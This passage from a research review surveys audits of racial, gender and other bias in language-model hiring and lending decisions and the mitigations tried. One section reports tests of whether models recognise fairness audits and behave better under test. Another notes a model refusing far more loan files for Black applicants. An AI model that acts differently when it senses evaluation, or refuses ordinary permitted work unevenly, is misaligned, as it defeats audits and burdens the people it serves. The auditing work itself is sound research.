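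Preferences for women in scoring also appear outside American résumés. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) tested five models in a Japanese setting, and all five scored female-named candidates higher on average. The effect was 0.34 standard deviations in Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.38 in GPT-4o, but in Llama 3.3 70B it was too small to distinguish from chance.

There is much less evidence on age and disability, even though human employers discriminate on both. Keita and colleagues cite a review of field experiments from 2005 to 2020 that found this discrimination was at least as severe as ethnic discrimination. *Minimal But Conditional* (2026) tested three current models and found a preference for candidates who appeared more experienced. Most of this preference came from how the researchers had built the résumés, and only a modest effect remained when the prompt was casual. Older applicants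 usually have more experience, so changing the dates on a résumé to test for age bias also changes the qualifications.

None of the large name-based audits covers disability, since a name does not reveal it. Keita and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kate Glazko and colleagues in which GPT-4 ranked a résumé lower when it listed disability-related awards. Telling the model to be fair reduced the bias. GPT-4 is obsolete, but the penalty is consistent with the later comparison of pretrained and instruction-tuned models, in which tuning increased the disadvantage of disabled candidates.

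### Gaps across whole applicant pools

Real groups of applicants differ in education and experience, and these differences can add to a model's response to names or offset it. Yu and colleagues built their résumés to preserve such differences, using survey data on American workers in five occupations. They then divided the gap in average scores between men and women into three parts:

$$\text{total}=\text{direct}+\text{proxy}+\text{qualifications}$$

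The qualifications part comes from education and years of experience, the proxy part comes from the name and home state, and the direct part is the remainder. Positive numbers favour men. When GPT-4o-mini scored software developers, the total gender gap was −0.03 points out of 100, indistinguishable from zero. The direct part was −0.88, the proxy part −0.78 and the qualifications part +1.63.

The direct part is puzzling because these résumés did not state gender. Yu and colleagues attribute it to the model inferring gender from the other fields. Another possible explanation is that they sorted first names into only three groups (mostly male, mostly female and neutral) for the calculation, so some effects of individual names may have ended up in the direct part. Adding the direct and proxy parts together is safer than interpreting them separately. Combined, the model's response to everything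 except qualifications favoured women by 1.66 points. This almost exactly offset men's advantage in qualifications, so an employer comparing average scores would have seen almost no gap between men and women.

Opposing direct and indirect effects produced a total gap close to zero in only 6 of 120 cases. In another part of the study, models that can process images scored résumés with and without a generated photograph. For construction labourers, the photograph increased InternVL2-8B's gap in favour of men from 0.07 to 7.2 points.

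Anzenberg and colleagues used data from real applicants, who had reported their own race and gender and whose results were known. They removed names and contact details, had nine language models score each candidate, and counted a score at or above the model's median as a selection. For eight of the nine models, the lowest adverse impact ratio by race was below the 0.8 warning level. For Eightfold's own model, Match Score, it was 0.957. Match Score also better predicted which candidates employers advanced, with an AUC of 0.85 compared with 0.74 to 0.77 for the others.

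The low ratios mainly reflect gaps other than the one between Black and white applicants. GPT-4o's ratio of 0.774 compares Native American applicants, 59.3% of whom it selected, with Asian applicants, 76.6% of whom it selected. It selected 65.9% of Black applicants and 68.5% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.96. Taking the lowest ratio among seven groups also exaggerates the gap when some groups are small, because chance pushes their rates up or down.

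Anzenberg and colleagues attribute these disparities to bias in the language models, but the applicants may have differed in qualifications. Their best evidence against this is that Match Score selected the groups at nearly equal rates and still predicted better than the language models, which suggests that accuracy did not require the gaps. However, Eightfold chose the data, the prompt and the cut-off. It measured success by whether an employer interviewed or hired the candidate. If employers had seen Match Score's ratings when deciding, its predictions would look better than they were.

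### An audit that tested its own sensitivity

An audit that finds no gap is informative only if it could have detected one, and Vohra and Ravikiran designed theirs with this in mind. In an earlier benchmark on charitable aid, models favoured minority applicants when rating appeals one at a time but penalised some groups when ranking appeals side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran wanted to test this reversal because, if it holds generally, it could explain why hiring audits disagree.

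The study used 12 profiles each for hiring, consumer lending and medical triage, and paired each profile in turn with 40 names, five for each combination of four races and two genders. Five models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra, Kimi K3, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.5-397B) rated each application from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision, and ranked applications in sets of four. Including follow-up tests, the models received 40,726 requests. The 36 planned comparisons tested Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants against white applicants, and women against men, in each field and format.

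None was significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and the reversal did not appear. In hiring, the models accepted 56% of applications, and the Black–white gap was −0.2 percentage points (interval −0.5 to +0.2). The models rated Black-named applicants 0.047 points higher on the five-point scale, about half the advantage in the charity benchmark.

The lending results were similar. The models approved 56% of applications, with no significant gap between groups. They rated Black-named applicants 0.045 points higher on average, equivalent to raising one applicant in 22 by one point. This difference was not significant after accounting for the 36 comparisons made. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 0.3% of the time, which is low enough for a single comparison, but with 36 the threshold is about 0.14%.

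Vohra and Ravikiran then tested what their method could detect by planting artificial gaps of known size in the triage rankings and running the usual analysis. It estimated a planted gap of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19. It could not distinguish gaps of 0.10 or 0.05, the sizes in dispute, from zero.

Their second check was an *equivalence test*. An ordinary test asks whether the data rule out a gap of zero. An equivalence test asks whether they rule out a gap as large as some margin $m$, chosen in advance. For an estimate $d$ with standard error $s$, the gap counts as smaller than the margin if

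$$-m<d-1.645\,s\quad\text{and}\quad d+1.645\,s<m$$

For hiring rankings, the margin was 0.067 places, the largest racial gap in the charity benchmark's rankings. The estimate for Black applicants was 0.008 with a standard error of 0.027, giving a range of −0.036 to 0.052, which is inside the margin. The original data were too imprecise to support this conclusion, and Vohra and Ravikiran disclose that they reached it only by collecting more data after seeing the first results. Hiring ratings also fell within their margin, but narrowly, with a limit of 0.084 against a margin of 0.090. For rankings in lending and triage, the audit could not rule out a penalty as large as the one in the charity benchmark.

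### Whether models recognise the test

A model that recognises a fairness test might act more fairly during the test than in real use. Vohra and Ravikiran used transparent and disguised rankings to study this. A transparent set contained the same profile four times, each time under a name associated with a different race. A disguised set contained four profiles of different quality, and the researchers rotated the names so that each race appeared equally often at each quality level and list position.

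The models declared a tie in every transparent set. When asked afterwards in an open question what the request was for, they described 89% of these sets as a test of fairness or bias. The results were the same for sets in which the copies differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood: the models tied every one and described 89% as a bias test. Since a tie is the correct answer for identical applications, we cannot tell from the ties whether the models were hiding a preference.

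When asked an open question, the models recognised only 2% of disguised sets as bias tests. When the researchers instead offered a list of possible purposes that included a bias test, the models chose that option for 70% of disguised sets. They also chose it for 74% of similar sets that contained no demographic contrast, so the list seems to have suggested the answer. In the open question, the models never described an application shown on its own as a bias test. This makes it less likely that audits of one application at a time, like that of Gao and colleagues, mainly measure models behaving well because they recognise a test, but it doesn't rule that out, since a model's description of a request may differ from what affects its decision.

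### List order and forced choices

In the disguised rankings, being listed first raised an application by 0.11 places, an effect of 0.094 standard deviations. The largest demographic effect was 0.049 standard deviations. The difference between the two was within the margin of error, so listing order mattered about as much as any demographic trait, but not reliably more.

Other models are biased toward résumés that come later. When Roy and colleagues gave four open models two résumés for a job, all four chose the stronger one more often when it came second. Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the stronger résumé less than half the time when it came first.

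An audit can cancel out a model's preference for applicants early in a list by testing every order, but an employer usually runs a list once. If the software lists applicants alphabetically, the model will favour certain surnames, and surnames starting with some letters are more common in some ethnic groups. An audit with randomised order would not find that bias.

Position effects can also combine with a forced choice to produce apparent bias. Chen and Xiao had nine open models compare versions of the same résumé with different cultural cues. When the models had to choose, they selected the minority versions at 0.39 times the rate of the Anglo version, which is equivalent to the minority version winning about 28 of 100 direct comparisons. A ratio that low would normally indicate severe adverse impact. But the models mostly picked whichever version came first, and a version with no cultural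 cues beat those of every group, including the Anglo one. When Chen and Xiao allowed ties, seven of the nine models declared one in at least 94% of comparisons, and the apparent impact disappeared.

Chen and Xiao are right to call the 0.39 ratio an artefact of the forced choice if the question is whether the models rated minority candidates lower. But some employers' software also has to rank candidates in a strict order. If it consistently breaks ties against one group, applicants in that group lose interviews even though the model would have rated them equal to the others. Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties throughout, so their null result does not apply to such software.

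Errors in assigning names can produce even larger gaps. When Vohra and Ravikiran reworded their instructions on a smaller sample, Black-named applications appeared to receive 0.32 points less under one version. They then found that the Black names in this sample were on weaker profiles. Comparing names on the same profiles reduced the gap to 0.01.

### What a null result on names leaves open

Names also suggest class, education and whether someone is an immigrant, which makes a null result ambiguous. If a model adds a point for a Black applicant but subtracts one for a name it associates with poverty, the two effects cancel. The model would still add a point for a Black applicant with a more middle-class name and subtract one for a white applicant whose name it associates with poverty. A null result could also occur because the model did not infer race or gender from the names. Gaebler and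 colleagues checked this and found that, in most cases, their models identified the intended race and gender more than 90% of the time. Vohra and Ravikiran did not measure it.

An audit may also find no bias because the decision it measures responds to very little. When Roy and colleagues removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's résumé, MiniMax-M3's average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5, but the model still shortlisted every version in every run. An audit of its yes-or-no decisions on that résumé would almost certainly find no effect of names, because even removing qualifications did not change them. Auditors can guard against this by checking that the screener responds to real differences in quality. *Minimal But Conditional* did so, then tried to provoke bias with weaker candidates, looser prompts and language about cultural fit. Race and gender effects stayed very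 small, though the open model it tested reacted to a few explicit signals of minority status. This is stronger evidence than a single null result, but the finding does not hold for every model and prompt, since Karvonen and Marks produced gaps of up to 12 points by adding company details.

Even a precise null result can fail to rule out effects that matter at scale. Gao and colleagues' interval for GPT-5.4-mini extends to 0.48 percentage points in favour of Black names. If a screener judged a million applicants from each group, a gap of that size would give applicants with Black names 4,800 more interviews.

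The most important limit of name-swap tests is that they miss the effect of proxies. Gaebler and colleagues point out that a screener would pass such a test perfectly if it deleted every name before judging. When they removed names, pronouns and other obvious signs of race and gender from their Texas applications, a simple classifier could still predict both quite accurately, and GPT-3.5's adverse impact ratios changed relatively little.

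If an audit finds that names have no average effect on a screener's decisions, deleting names from applications cannot do much to narrow the gap between groups. An employer might still delete them to prevent individual decisions from changing with the name, which the average does not measure.

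## What lending audits have found

A loan application consists mostly of numbers, so an audit can express a gap between demographic groups in units that lenders use, such as extra interest or an equivalent drop in credit score. The first audits of language models in lending used applications that stated the applicant's race, which real applications rarely do. Later audits replaced race with a name, a college or a neighbourhood, which can remain after redaction.

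### Files that state the applicant's race

Bowen, Stein and colleagues started with 1,000 real US mortgage applications from 2022 (*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, 2024, revised August 2025). They made six versions of each, one for each combination of race (Black or white) and credit score (640, 715 or 790). They then asked GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from early 2024, whether to approve the loan and what interest rate to offer, from 3% to 10% in half-point steps.

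For the answer $y$ to version $m$ of application $i$, they estimated

$$y_{i,m}=\beta_C\,\text{Score}_{i,m}+\beta_B\,\text{Black}_{i,m}+\phi_i+u_{i,m}$$

Here $\phi_i$ captures everything the six versions share, such as income and debt, and $u_{i,m}$ is the error, so $\beta_B$ is the average gap between the Black and white versions of the same application. GPT-4 Turbo approved the Black versions 8.5 percentage points less often and offered them rates 0.35 percentage points (35 basis points) higher.

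A 61-point rise in credit score increased approvals by 4.3 percentage points and lowered the interest rate by 69 basis points. Being labelled Black therefore reduced approvals about as much as a 120-point drop in credit score (8.5/4.3 × 61), and raised the interest rate about as much as a 30-point drop.

The racial gaps were wider for weaker applicants. At a credit score of 654, the approval gap was 13.3 percentage points and the interest-rate gap was 47 basis points, or roughly $35,000 in extra interest over 30 years on an average loan. The gaps were also wider for applicants with high debt relative to income or a large loan relative to the home's value. The approval gap may have been smaller for strong applicants partly because the model approved nearly all of them, whatever their race. That cannot explain the pattern in interest rates, which have no such ceiling.

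Bowen and colleagues repeated the test on seven other models from 2023 and 2024, all now obsolete.

| Model | White versions approved | Black versions approved | Extra interest for Black versions, basis points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) | 74% | 42% | 47 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2024) | 90% | 82% | 37 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 87% | 87% | 9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 96% | 87% | 35 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 97% | 96% | 19 |
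| Claude 3 Opus | 84% | 74% | 24 |
| Llama 3 8B | 100% | 100% | 7 |
| Llama 3 70B | 99% | 99% | 24 |

All eight models recommended charging Black applicants more, including the three that approved both groups equally often. An audit that checked only approvals would have missed the disparity in those three. Claude 3 Opus also declined to answer for 26% of the Black versions of the applications but for fewer than 1% of the white versions, often with the explanation that race should play no part in the decision. A lender using it would have had to process many more Black applicants' files than white applicants' files some other way.

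GPT-4 Turbo also approved Hispanic applicants 1.2 percentage points less often than applicants whose files stated no race, and set their interest rates 12 basis points higher. Asian and white applicants got slightly lower interest rates than applicants with no stated race. The model approved 70-year-olds 1.6 percentage points less often than 30-year-olds and set their interest rates 17 basis points higher. Its decisions did not differ significantly between men and women.

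A model can favor a group in approvals but disadvantage it in interest rates. Cook and Kazinnik gave Mistral 7B only an applicant's race and credit score. Among applicants with scores below 600, the model charged Black applicants higher interest rates than white applicants but was more confident about approving them. Both gaps largely closed at scores above 650.

### Names, cities and files without race

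Bowen and colleagues deleted race from loan files and tested two signals of it that might remain. Distinctively Black names lowered GPT-4 Turbo's approval rate by 1.3 percentage points and raised its interest rates by 10 basis points. Other files omitted the name and placed the borrower in the city with either the highest or the lowest Black share of population in the state. Interest rates were 6 basis points higher for borrowers in the city with the highest share, with no detectable effect on approvals. City is a weak signal of race, because in twelve states the two cities' Black shares differed by less than five percentage points.

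Another test gives some of the best evidence for redaction. The researchers matched 1,000 approved mortgages with the borrowers' real credit scores and gave GPT-4 Turbo the files without name, race or city. It suggested rates 30 basis points higher for Black borrowers. After the researchers accounted for credit score, debt and the size of the loan relative to the home's value, the gap was 5.5 basis points and no longer statistically significant. When the files stated the borrowers' true race, the adjusted gap was 43 basis points.

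Deleting race therefore removed most of the gap in a file made up almost entirely of financial figures. The remaining gap has a margin of error of about ten basis points either way. The test also covers only interest rates on loans that lenders had approved, so it does not show what would have happened to the applicants they rejected.

Bowen and colleagues argue that the extra interest does not reflect risk, since Black and white borrowers in this sample fell behind on payments at similar rates. But the estimated difference of 1.1 percentage points is imprecise, with a margin of error of about eight points in a sample where about 10% of borrowers fell behind.

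### Replacing race with a college

Cook and Kazinnik tested a stronger proxy on five open models that were current in July 2024. They simulated 197 mortgage applicants with finances resembling those of real borrowers in 2019. One version of the prompt stated the applicant's race, and another named his university, either Howard, which is historically Black, or Brigham Young, where less than 1% of students are Black. They ran each version with only a credit score and again with a fuller financial profile, including income, debt, loan amount and loan-to-value ratio (the loan as a share of the home's value).

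The table shows the average extra interest, in basis points, for the applicant described as Black or as a Howard graduate.

| Model | Race stated, score only | Race stated, full profile | College named, score only | College named, full profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59 | 5 | 42 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13 | 32 | 1 | 16 |
| Mistral 7B | 20 | 14 | 27 | 1 |
| Command R | −97 | 23 | −13 | 12 |
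| Command R+ | 10 | 16 | 24 | 12 |

With the full profile, replacing race with a college narrowed the gap in every model, but at least half of it remained in four of the five. The fuller profile nearly eliminated the gap in Llama 3.1 8B but widened it in Llama 3.1 70B. When the file stated race, the 70B model's gap averaged 32 basis points across the 197 applicants, but it came from only 34 of them, whose rates differed by nearly two percentage points on average.

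Cook and Kazinnik compare the models with human lending using a 2022 study by Stephen Popick, which found that minority borrowers paid 13.1 basis points more overall and 6.5 more after adjustment for their finances. The adjusted figure is the better match for the full-profile tests. Four of the five models exceeded it when the file stated race, and three did when the file named a college. Cook and Kazinnik write that three models exceeded 13.1 basis points in the college test, but their table shows only one, Llama 3.1 70B.

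The benchmark is also unsettled. Cook and Kazinnik cite another estimate of the gap in human lending, about half a basis point, based on a broader set of loans and more adjustments. A gap in real loans can also include differences in risk that the researchers could not observe, while two simulated applicants with the same finances have no such differences.

Comparing Howard with Brigham Young changes religion and region as well as race. Nearly all Brigham Young students belong to the Mormon church. The pairs that Karvonen and Marks used for hiring, such as Howard and Georgetown, isolate race better.

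Cook and Kazinnik examined the models' internal representations to check whether the models treated the college as a sign of race. They compared sentences that differed only in the words "Black" and "white" to find a direction that encodes race, then measured how closely the representation of each word in a loan prompt aligned with that direction at each *layer*, one of the successive stages of a model's computation. The signal peaked at the name of the college and was weak or absent elsewhere. In Mistral, it appeared mainly in the last few layers for approval decisions, and also in some of the earliest layers for interest-rate decisions.

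This is good evidence that a model can encode race even when race is not in the file, but it is not evidence that the model uses race to set the rate. When Mistral had the full profile, naming the college changed its average rate by only one basis point.

Mistral's treatment of applicants also depended on the role assigned in the prompt. When given only race and credit score, it charged Black applicants 31 basis points more than white applicants in the role of a white loan officer, and 37 basis points less in the role of a Black one. When given race and a full profile, it charged Black applicants more in both roles, by 14 basis points as a white loan officer and 7 as a Black one.

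### The same borrower in two neighbourhoods

In the largest test of a proxy in lending, Agarwal and colleagues used neighbourhoods. They took 8,373 real applications from 2023 for conventional home-purchase loans in California, Texas, New York, Georgia and Illinois. Lenders had denied all of them, and all came from census tracts that were at least half Black, half Hispanic or 30% Asian. For each application, they found a tract in the same metropolitan area that was at least 70% white and had a relative income within 10% of the original tract's.

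In an invented example of a pair, a household earning $110,000 near New York City applies to borrow $420,000. Its debt payments take 44% of its income, and the loan would cover 90% of the home's value. In the minority version, the file lists the tract's income as 88% of the metropolitan figure and its population as 83% minority. The white version is identical except that these figures are 91% and 17%.

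If a model denies one version and approves the other, the pair counts toward the gap in denials. If it denies both, the reasons it gives are compared. Suppose the model cites debt for the white version, but debt and collateral for the minority version. The minority household would then have two problems to fix before reapplying. The loan is the same share of the home's value in both files, so the household's own finances don't support the extra reason.

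Agarwal and colleagues tested four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. One of them, Llama-Open-Finance-8B, is Llama 3.1 8B with further training on finance. The researchers ran separate tests for each of the 15 combinations of state and minority group.

| Model | Average excess in denials for the minority version, points | Combinations with significantly more denials | Combinations with significantly more reasons |
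|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.0 | 15 of 15 | 14 of 15 |
| Llama-Open-Finance-8B | 8.8 | 13 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.1 | 11 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.6 | 2 of 15 | 12 of 15 |

The widest gap was for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where Llama 3.1 8B denied 54.7% of the minority versions and 34.0% of the white ones, a difference of 20.6 points before rounding. Across the 373 pairs, changing the neighbourhood must have reversed at least 77 decisions. The averages in the table give a combination with 44 pairs the same weight as one with 1,690. Weighting every pair equally lowers Llama 3.1 8B's average from 12.0 to about 10.4 points.

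### Unequal reasons for denial

Mistral denied the two versions at almost the same rate but gave more reasons for denying the minority version, a difference that an audit of decisions alone would have missed. For Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, it listed an average of 3.47 reasons, compared with 2.56 for the white version. It also cited the uninformative "other" in 51.3% of the minority denials and 7.7% of the white ones.

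The most widespread difference was in collateral, which Llama 3.1 8B cited significantly more often for the minority version in 13 of the 15 combinations. In the same New York neighbourhoods, the rates were 39.7% for the minority version and 25.4% for the other. The researchers had matched the tracts on income, so the main remaining difference was their racial make-up. This weakens a lender's possible defence that a home's location affects how easily the bank could resell it.

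The models' reasons only partly matched those of lenders. Agarwal and colleagues point to a study of confidential mortgage records, which found that lenders cited collateral less often for applicants of colour than for comparable white applicants but cited "other" more often, as the models did for minority neighbourhoods. The researchers also compared each model's reasons with those the lender had recorded for the same application, dividing the number of reasons on both lists by the number on either. The average overlap ranged from 0.21 to 0.40. In three of the models, it was slightly lower for the minority version, even though that was the version the lender had judged, so the models' extra reasons mostly weren't the lender's.

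Training on finance changed the bias without removing it. Llama-Open-Finance-8B had a smaller gap in denials than the general model, but it cited insufficient cash more often for the minority version in eight combinations and credit history in seven. The general model showed neither difference. For Black neighbourhoods in Georgia, the finance model cited credit history in 52.6% of denials for the minority version and 45.9% for the white version, although the files contained no credit history for either version.

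Agarwal and colleagues suggest that financial training may strengthen a model's association between minority neighbourhoods and lack of wealth. Comparing one specialised model with one general model can't establish this effect, but it shows that a lender shouldn't assume a finance model is fairer.

### Instructions not to discriminate

The researchers repeated the test with three instructions. The first was to obey the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the US law against discrimination in lending. The second was to ignore the neighbourhood's demographics and other characteristics. The third gave the model the role of a fair-lending examiner and described any influence of neighbourhood demographics as illegal. The table shows how much more often, on average, the model denied the minority version, in percentage points.

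| Model | No instruction | Ignore the neighbourhood | Obey the law | Act as an examiner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.0 | 5.6 | 10.3 | 14.1 |
| Llama-Open-Finance-8B | 8.8 | 8.2 | 9.2 | 9.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.1 | 4.6 | 6.8 | 3.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.8 |

No instruction narrowed the gap in all four models, and the examiner role widened it in three. The instruction to ignore the neighbourhood worked best, halving the gap in Llama 3.1 8B. But with that instruction, the model began to cite credit history more often for the minority version in ten combinations.

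Some instructions also made the reasons vaguer. Without an instruction, "other" was significantly more common for the minority version in 20 of the 60 combinations of model, state and group across the four models. That count rose to 35 when the prompt told the model to obey the law and to 29 when it cast the model as an examiner. Agarwal and colleagues describe this as a general effect of anti-bias prompts, but in their detailed results the count fell to 15 when the prompt told the model to ignore the neighbourhood.

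Qwen2.5 changed most when told to obey the law. It then gave fewer reasons for denying the minority versions of applications from Black neighbourhoods in Illinois than for denying the white versions, an average of 4.39 against 5.21. The lower count is not clearly an improvement, because the model cited "other" in 68.1% of those minority denials and 41.7% of the white ones.

Bowen and colleagues had better results with GPT-4 Turbo. Adding "You should use no bias in making this decision" before each question eliminated the approval gap and cut the interest-rate gap from 35 to 14 basis points. A reminder to comply with lending law removed only about 70% of the approval gap and 30% of the rate gap.

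The results may differ because the files in the GPT-4 Turbo study stated race, so the model could identify what to ignore. The neighbourhood study gives this explanation little support, because its examiner instruction also named the neighbourhood's demographics and still widened the gap in three of the four models. GPT-4 Turbo is probably much more capable than those four small models, which may matter more than the wording of the instruction.

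### How far the design explains the neighbourhood gaps

The file in the neighbourhood study includes the minority share of the tract's population. That comes close to naming the applicant's race, and a lender could delete it as easily as a name. The study therefore measures how models respond when told a neighbourhood's racial make-up, not whether they would infer it from an address. The comparison of cities comes closest to testing that, and GPT-4 Turbo's rates differed by only 6 basis points between them.

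The files also omitted credit scores, savings and employment history. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made the models rely more on the neighbourhood. The college test partly supports this, since a fuller profile shrank the gap substantially in three of the five models, although it widened the gap in Llama 3.1 70B.

Lenders had denied every application in the sample, so an unusually large share were probably close to the threshold, which is another reason to expect smaller gaps in practice. The match on tract income was also inexact. If white tracts tend to be richer, the closest match will usually be slightly richer than the original, and income would explain a little of the gap.

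The researchers also formatted their prompts differently from the chats used in the models' post-training. The models still answered as requested, but they may have given less weight to the opening message containing the instructions against bias. This casts more doubt on the results for those instructions than on the basic gap. All four models were small, and larger ones might behave differently.

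A test with names suggests the type of cue matters. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, submitted 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications that differed only in whether the name was typical of Black or white Americans. Gemma 3 12B approved 27.13% of the Black-named versions and 27.27% of the white-named ones. The decisions differed in only 22 pairs, 12 of which favoured the white name. Qwen2.5 14B and Llama 3.1 8B showed no gap either.

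Llama 3.1 8B is also the model with the largest neighbourhood gap. If the two results are comparable, deleting names from its applications would achieve nothing, and the neighbourhood would still affect its decisions. The results may not be fully comparable, because the applications that had names also had credit scores. Testing names and neighbourhoods on the same applications would settle the question.

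### Comparison with conventional algorithms

*How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2022) found that the government's race-blind underwriting software was still less likely to approve minority applicants, who tended to have lower credit scores and larger loans relative to their homes' value. Risk factors also explained most of the racial gap in lenders' final decisions. A gap of one to two percentage points remained, and risks the researchers couldn't observe directly explained at least part of it.

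*Racial Disparities in the U.S. Mortgage Market* (Hurtado and Sakong, 2024) compared minority and white borrowers with the same characteristics at the same bank, and even with the same loan officer. Minority borrowers had less access to loans but paid almost the same rates. Where lenders used automated underwriting, the gap in access was smaller and the gap in cost was slightly larger.

Other evidence on pricing is less favourable to algorithms. Bowen and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Robert Bartlett and colleagues, which found that online lenders using conventional machine learning also charged marginalised borrowers higher interest rates.

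These studies measure outcome gaps, adjusted for risk, while most audits of language models measure counterfactual gaps, so a 12-point gap in an audit is not directly comparable with a two-point gap in real lending. The closest comparison is the test on the 1,000 approved mortgages. After adjustment for risk, real lenders charged Black borrowers about 3 basis points more, and GPT-4 Turbo would have charged them 5.5 basis points more without being told their race, but neither difference was statistically significant.

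### Models from 2026

Most current models don't show the penalties found in older ones, at least when the file states race. Chupilkin (2026), in *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models*, asked 18 recent models from 12 developers to rate an application for a $10,000 personal loan from 0 to 100. The applicant always had the same finances, including a credit score of 680 and an income of $50,000. The prompt varied race, sex, age, education and whether the applicant was a citizen of a Western country, which made 32 profiles. Each model rated every profile ten times.

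Black applicants scored 0.94 points higher than white applicants on average (95% interval 0.31 to 1.58), and women scored 0.53 points higher than men. Having a degree raised an applicant's score by 1.54 points, and being described as old lowered it by 0.41. White men without degrees had the lowest average score, 75.9, and Black women with degrees scored 2.9 points higher.

Fourteen of the 18 models rated Black applicants higher, but Claude Sonnet 5 rated them lower. The experiment used only one financial profile, so it didn't test whether the effect changes for weaker applicants, where the older models had their widest gaps. A one-point difference in ratings would change an approval decision only for applicants near a lender's cut-off.

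Vohra and Ravikiran tested five 2026 models and found no significant gap in lending when a name was the only demographic cue. Neither study varied the racial make-up of the applicant's neighbourhood, so it is unknown whether current frontier models would show the gaps that Agarwal and colleagues found in small models.

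## What reduces bias when removing fields does not

A neighbourhood, college or writing style can still affect a model's decision after the name is removed, so a firm that wants to narrow the remaining gap between groups needs more than redaction. It can change the model's input, change the model itself, or check and correct its results.

### Deleting more of the application

The most obvious step is to also remove everything that hints at a person's demographic group. Deleting enough text does hide the group. In Parasurama and Sedoc's study of American résumés, a classifier could barely detect gender after they deleted 40,000 of the most revealing words. But details that reveal a person's group are often also useful for making the decision.

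Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, measured how much accuracy models lose without gender and nationality. They trained conventional models to predict which of 528 volunteers would do well at adding numbers, as a stand-in for hiring, or return a loan in a trust game, as a stand-in for lending. Leaving out the two fields lowered accuracy from 91.3% to 84.5% for hiring and from 91.7% to 84.5% for lending. The researchers had no separate test set, so the true loss may be smaller.

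Deleting too much from applications can also hurt the people it is meant to protect. Suppose two applicants have each managed 30 volunteers, one at a mosque and the other at an animal shelter. A rule that removes religious references deletes the first applicant's only evidence of management experience and leaves the second's intact. Her application no longer shows her religion, but the model may now reject her for lack of experience. Replacing "mosque" with "community organisation" would hide her religion and keep the evidence, if a person or program recognises every such cue.

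### Altering a proxy instead of deleting it

Loan files consist mostly of numbers, which a program can adjust without deleting them. Sharma's example is the length of a credit history, which is useful but also a proxy for age. If a lender records every history longer than 15 years as 15, it can still tell a new borrower from an established one, but not a 45-year-old from a 75-year-old.

Sharma's framework generalises this idea in two steps. The first finds the value, or range of values $R$, of a field $x$ that most strongly indicates membership in a group. With $G=1$ for members, the field's *proxy capacity* is

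$$\kappa=\max_R P(G=1\mid x\in R)$$

The lender treats the field as a proxy if $\kappa$ reaches a threshold

$$T=\frac{B\pi}{1-\pi+B\pi}$$

where $\pi$ is the group's share of applicants and $B$ is the Bayes factor that the lender considers too revealing. With $B=19$ and a group that makes up 20% of applicants, the threshold is 83%. Using the maximum catches rare values that a correlation would miss. In one simulation, only 1% of people had a certain value and about 92% of them belonged to the group, yet the correlation between the value and the group was just 0.19.

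The second step adds a correction to the field, computed from the applicant's other fields $o$:

$$x'=x+a(o)$$

Training chooses the function $a$ that minimises

$$\kappa(x')^2+\lambda\cdot\text{average of }a(o)^2$$

using a smoothed version of $\kappa$. The first term penalises values that reveal the group, the second penalises large changes, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The lender needs group data to train the correction but not to apply it to a new applicant.

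Sharma tested this on Californian census data from 2018, with a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000. About 29% of people without a high-school diploma belonged to the census category "some other race", compared with 12% of the whole sample. Deleting the education field lowered the model's AUC from 0.896 to 0.887. The table shows the results of one type of correction.

| Version of the education field | Proxy capacity | AUC gained over deleting the field |
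|---|---|---|
| Original | 29.4% | 0.0102 |
| Random noise added | 25.6% | 0.0011 |
| Light correction | 24.0% | 0.0091 |
| Medium correction | 16.1% | 0.0079 |
| Strong correction | 14.0% | 0.0052 |

The medium correction removed most of what the field revealed about the group and kept about three-quarters of the field's predictive value. Random noise removed much less of the group information and destroyed nearly all of the predictive value.

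However, the correction depends only on fields that the lender's model also receives, so a flexible enough model could work out $a(o)$, subtract it and recover the original field. Sharma acknowledges that the method limits only what each field reveals alone, and that several fields together can still reveal the group. The main experiments measure proxy capacity and accuracy but do not test whether the gap in decisions narrows. Upstart, Sharma's employer, funded the research and has patents pending on some of the methods.

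For language models, Sharma suggests using a classifier to flag text that reveals an applicant's demographic group and a second program to rewrite it, for example by turning dialect into standard English. This remains a proposal, and rewriting could change the facts along with the style.

### Instructions against bias

Adding an instruction to the prompt is easy, and Karvonen and Marks cite two studies from 2023 in which a sentence or two against discrimination nearly eliminated race and gender gaps. They tested four instructions of their own, from a short reminder of the law to a detailed statement of fairness principles. When the prompt included company details, some combinations of model, company and instruction still produced gaps of up to 15 percentage points.

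Instructions to ignore the applicant's group had equally uneven results in lending tests. A one-sentence instruction eliminated GPT-4 Turbo's approval gap, but none of the three instructions that Agarwal and colleagues tried narrowed the neighbourhood gap in all four of their models. These instructions leave the information about the group in place, and the rest of the prompt can change how the model responds to both the instruction and the information. Employers can still include such an instruction, but they have to test it in the exact prompt they will use.

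### Neutralising race and gender inside the model

Karvonen and Marks also tried to make the information itself unusable, with a method called *affine concept editing*. It changes the lists of numbers, or *activations*, that a model computes at each layer for each piece of text. They applied it to race and gender in four steps:

1. They ran the model on invented scenarios about people from two groups, such as Black and white, and averaged the activations for each group. Call the averages $r_+$ and $r_-$.
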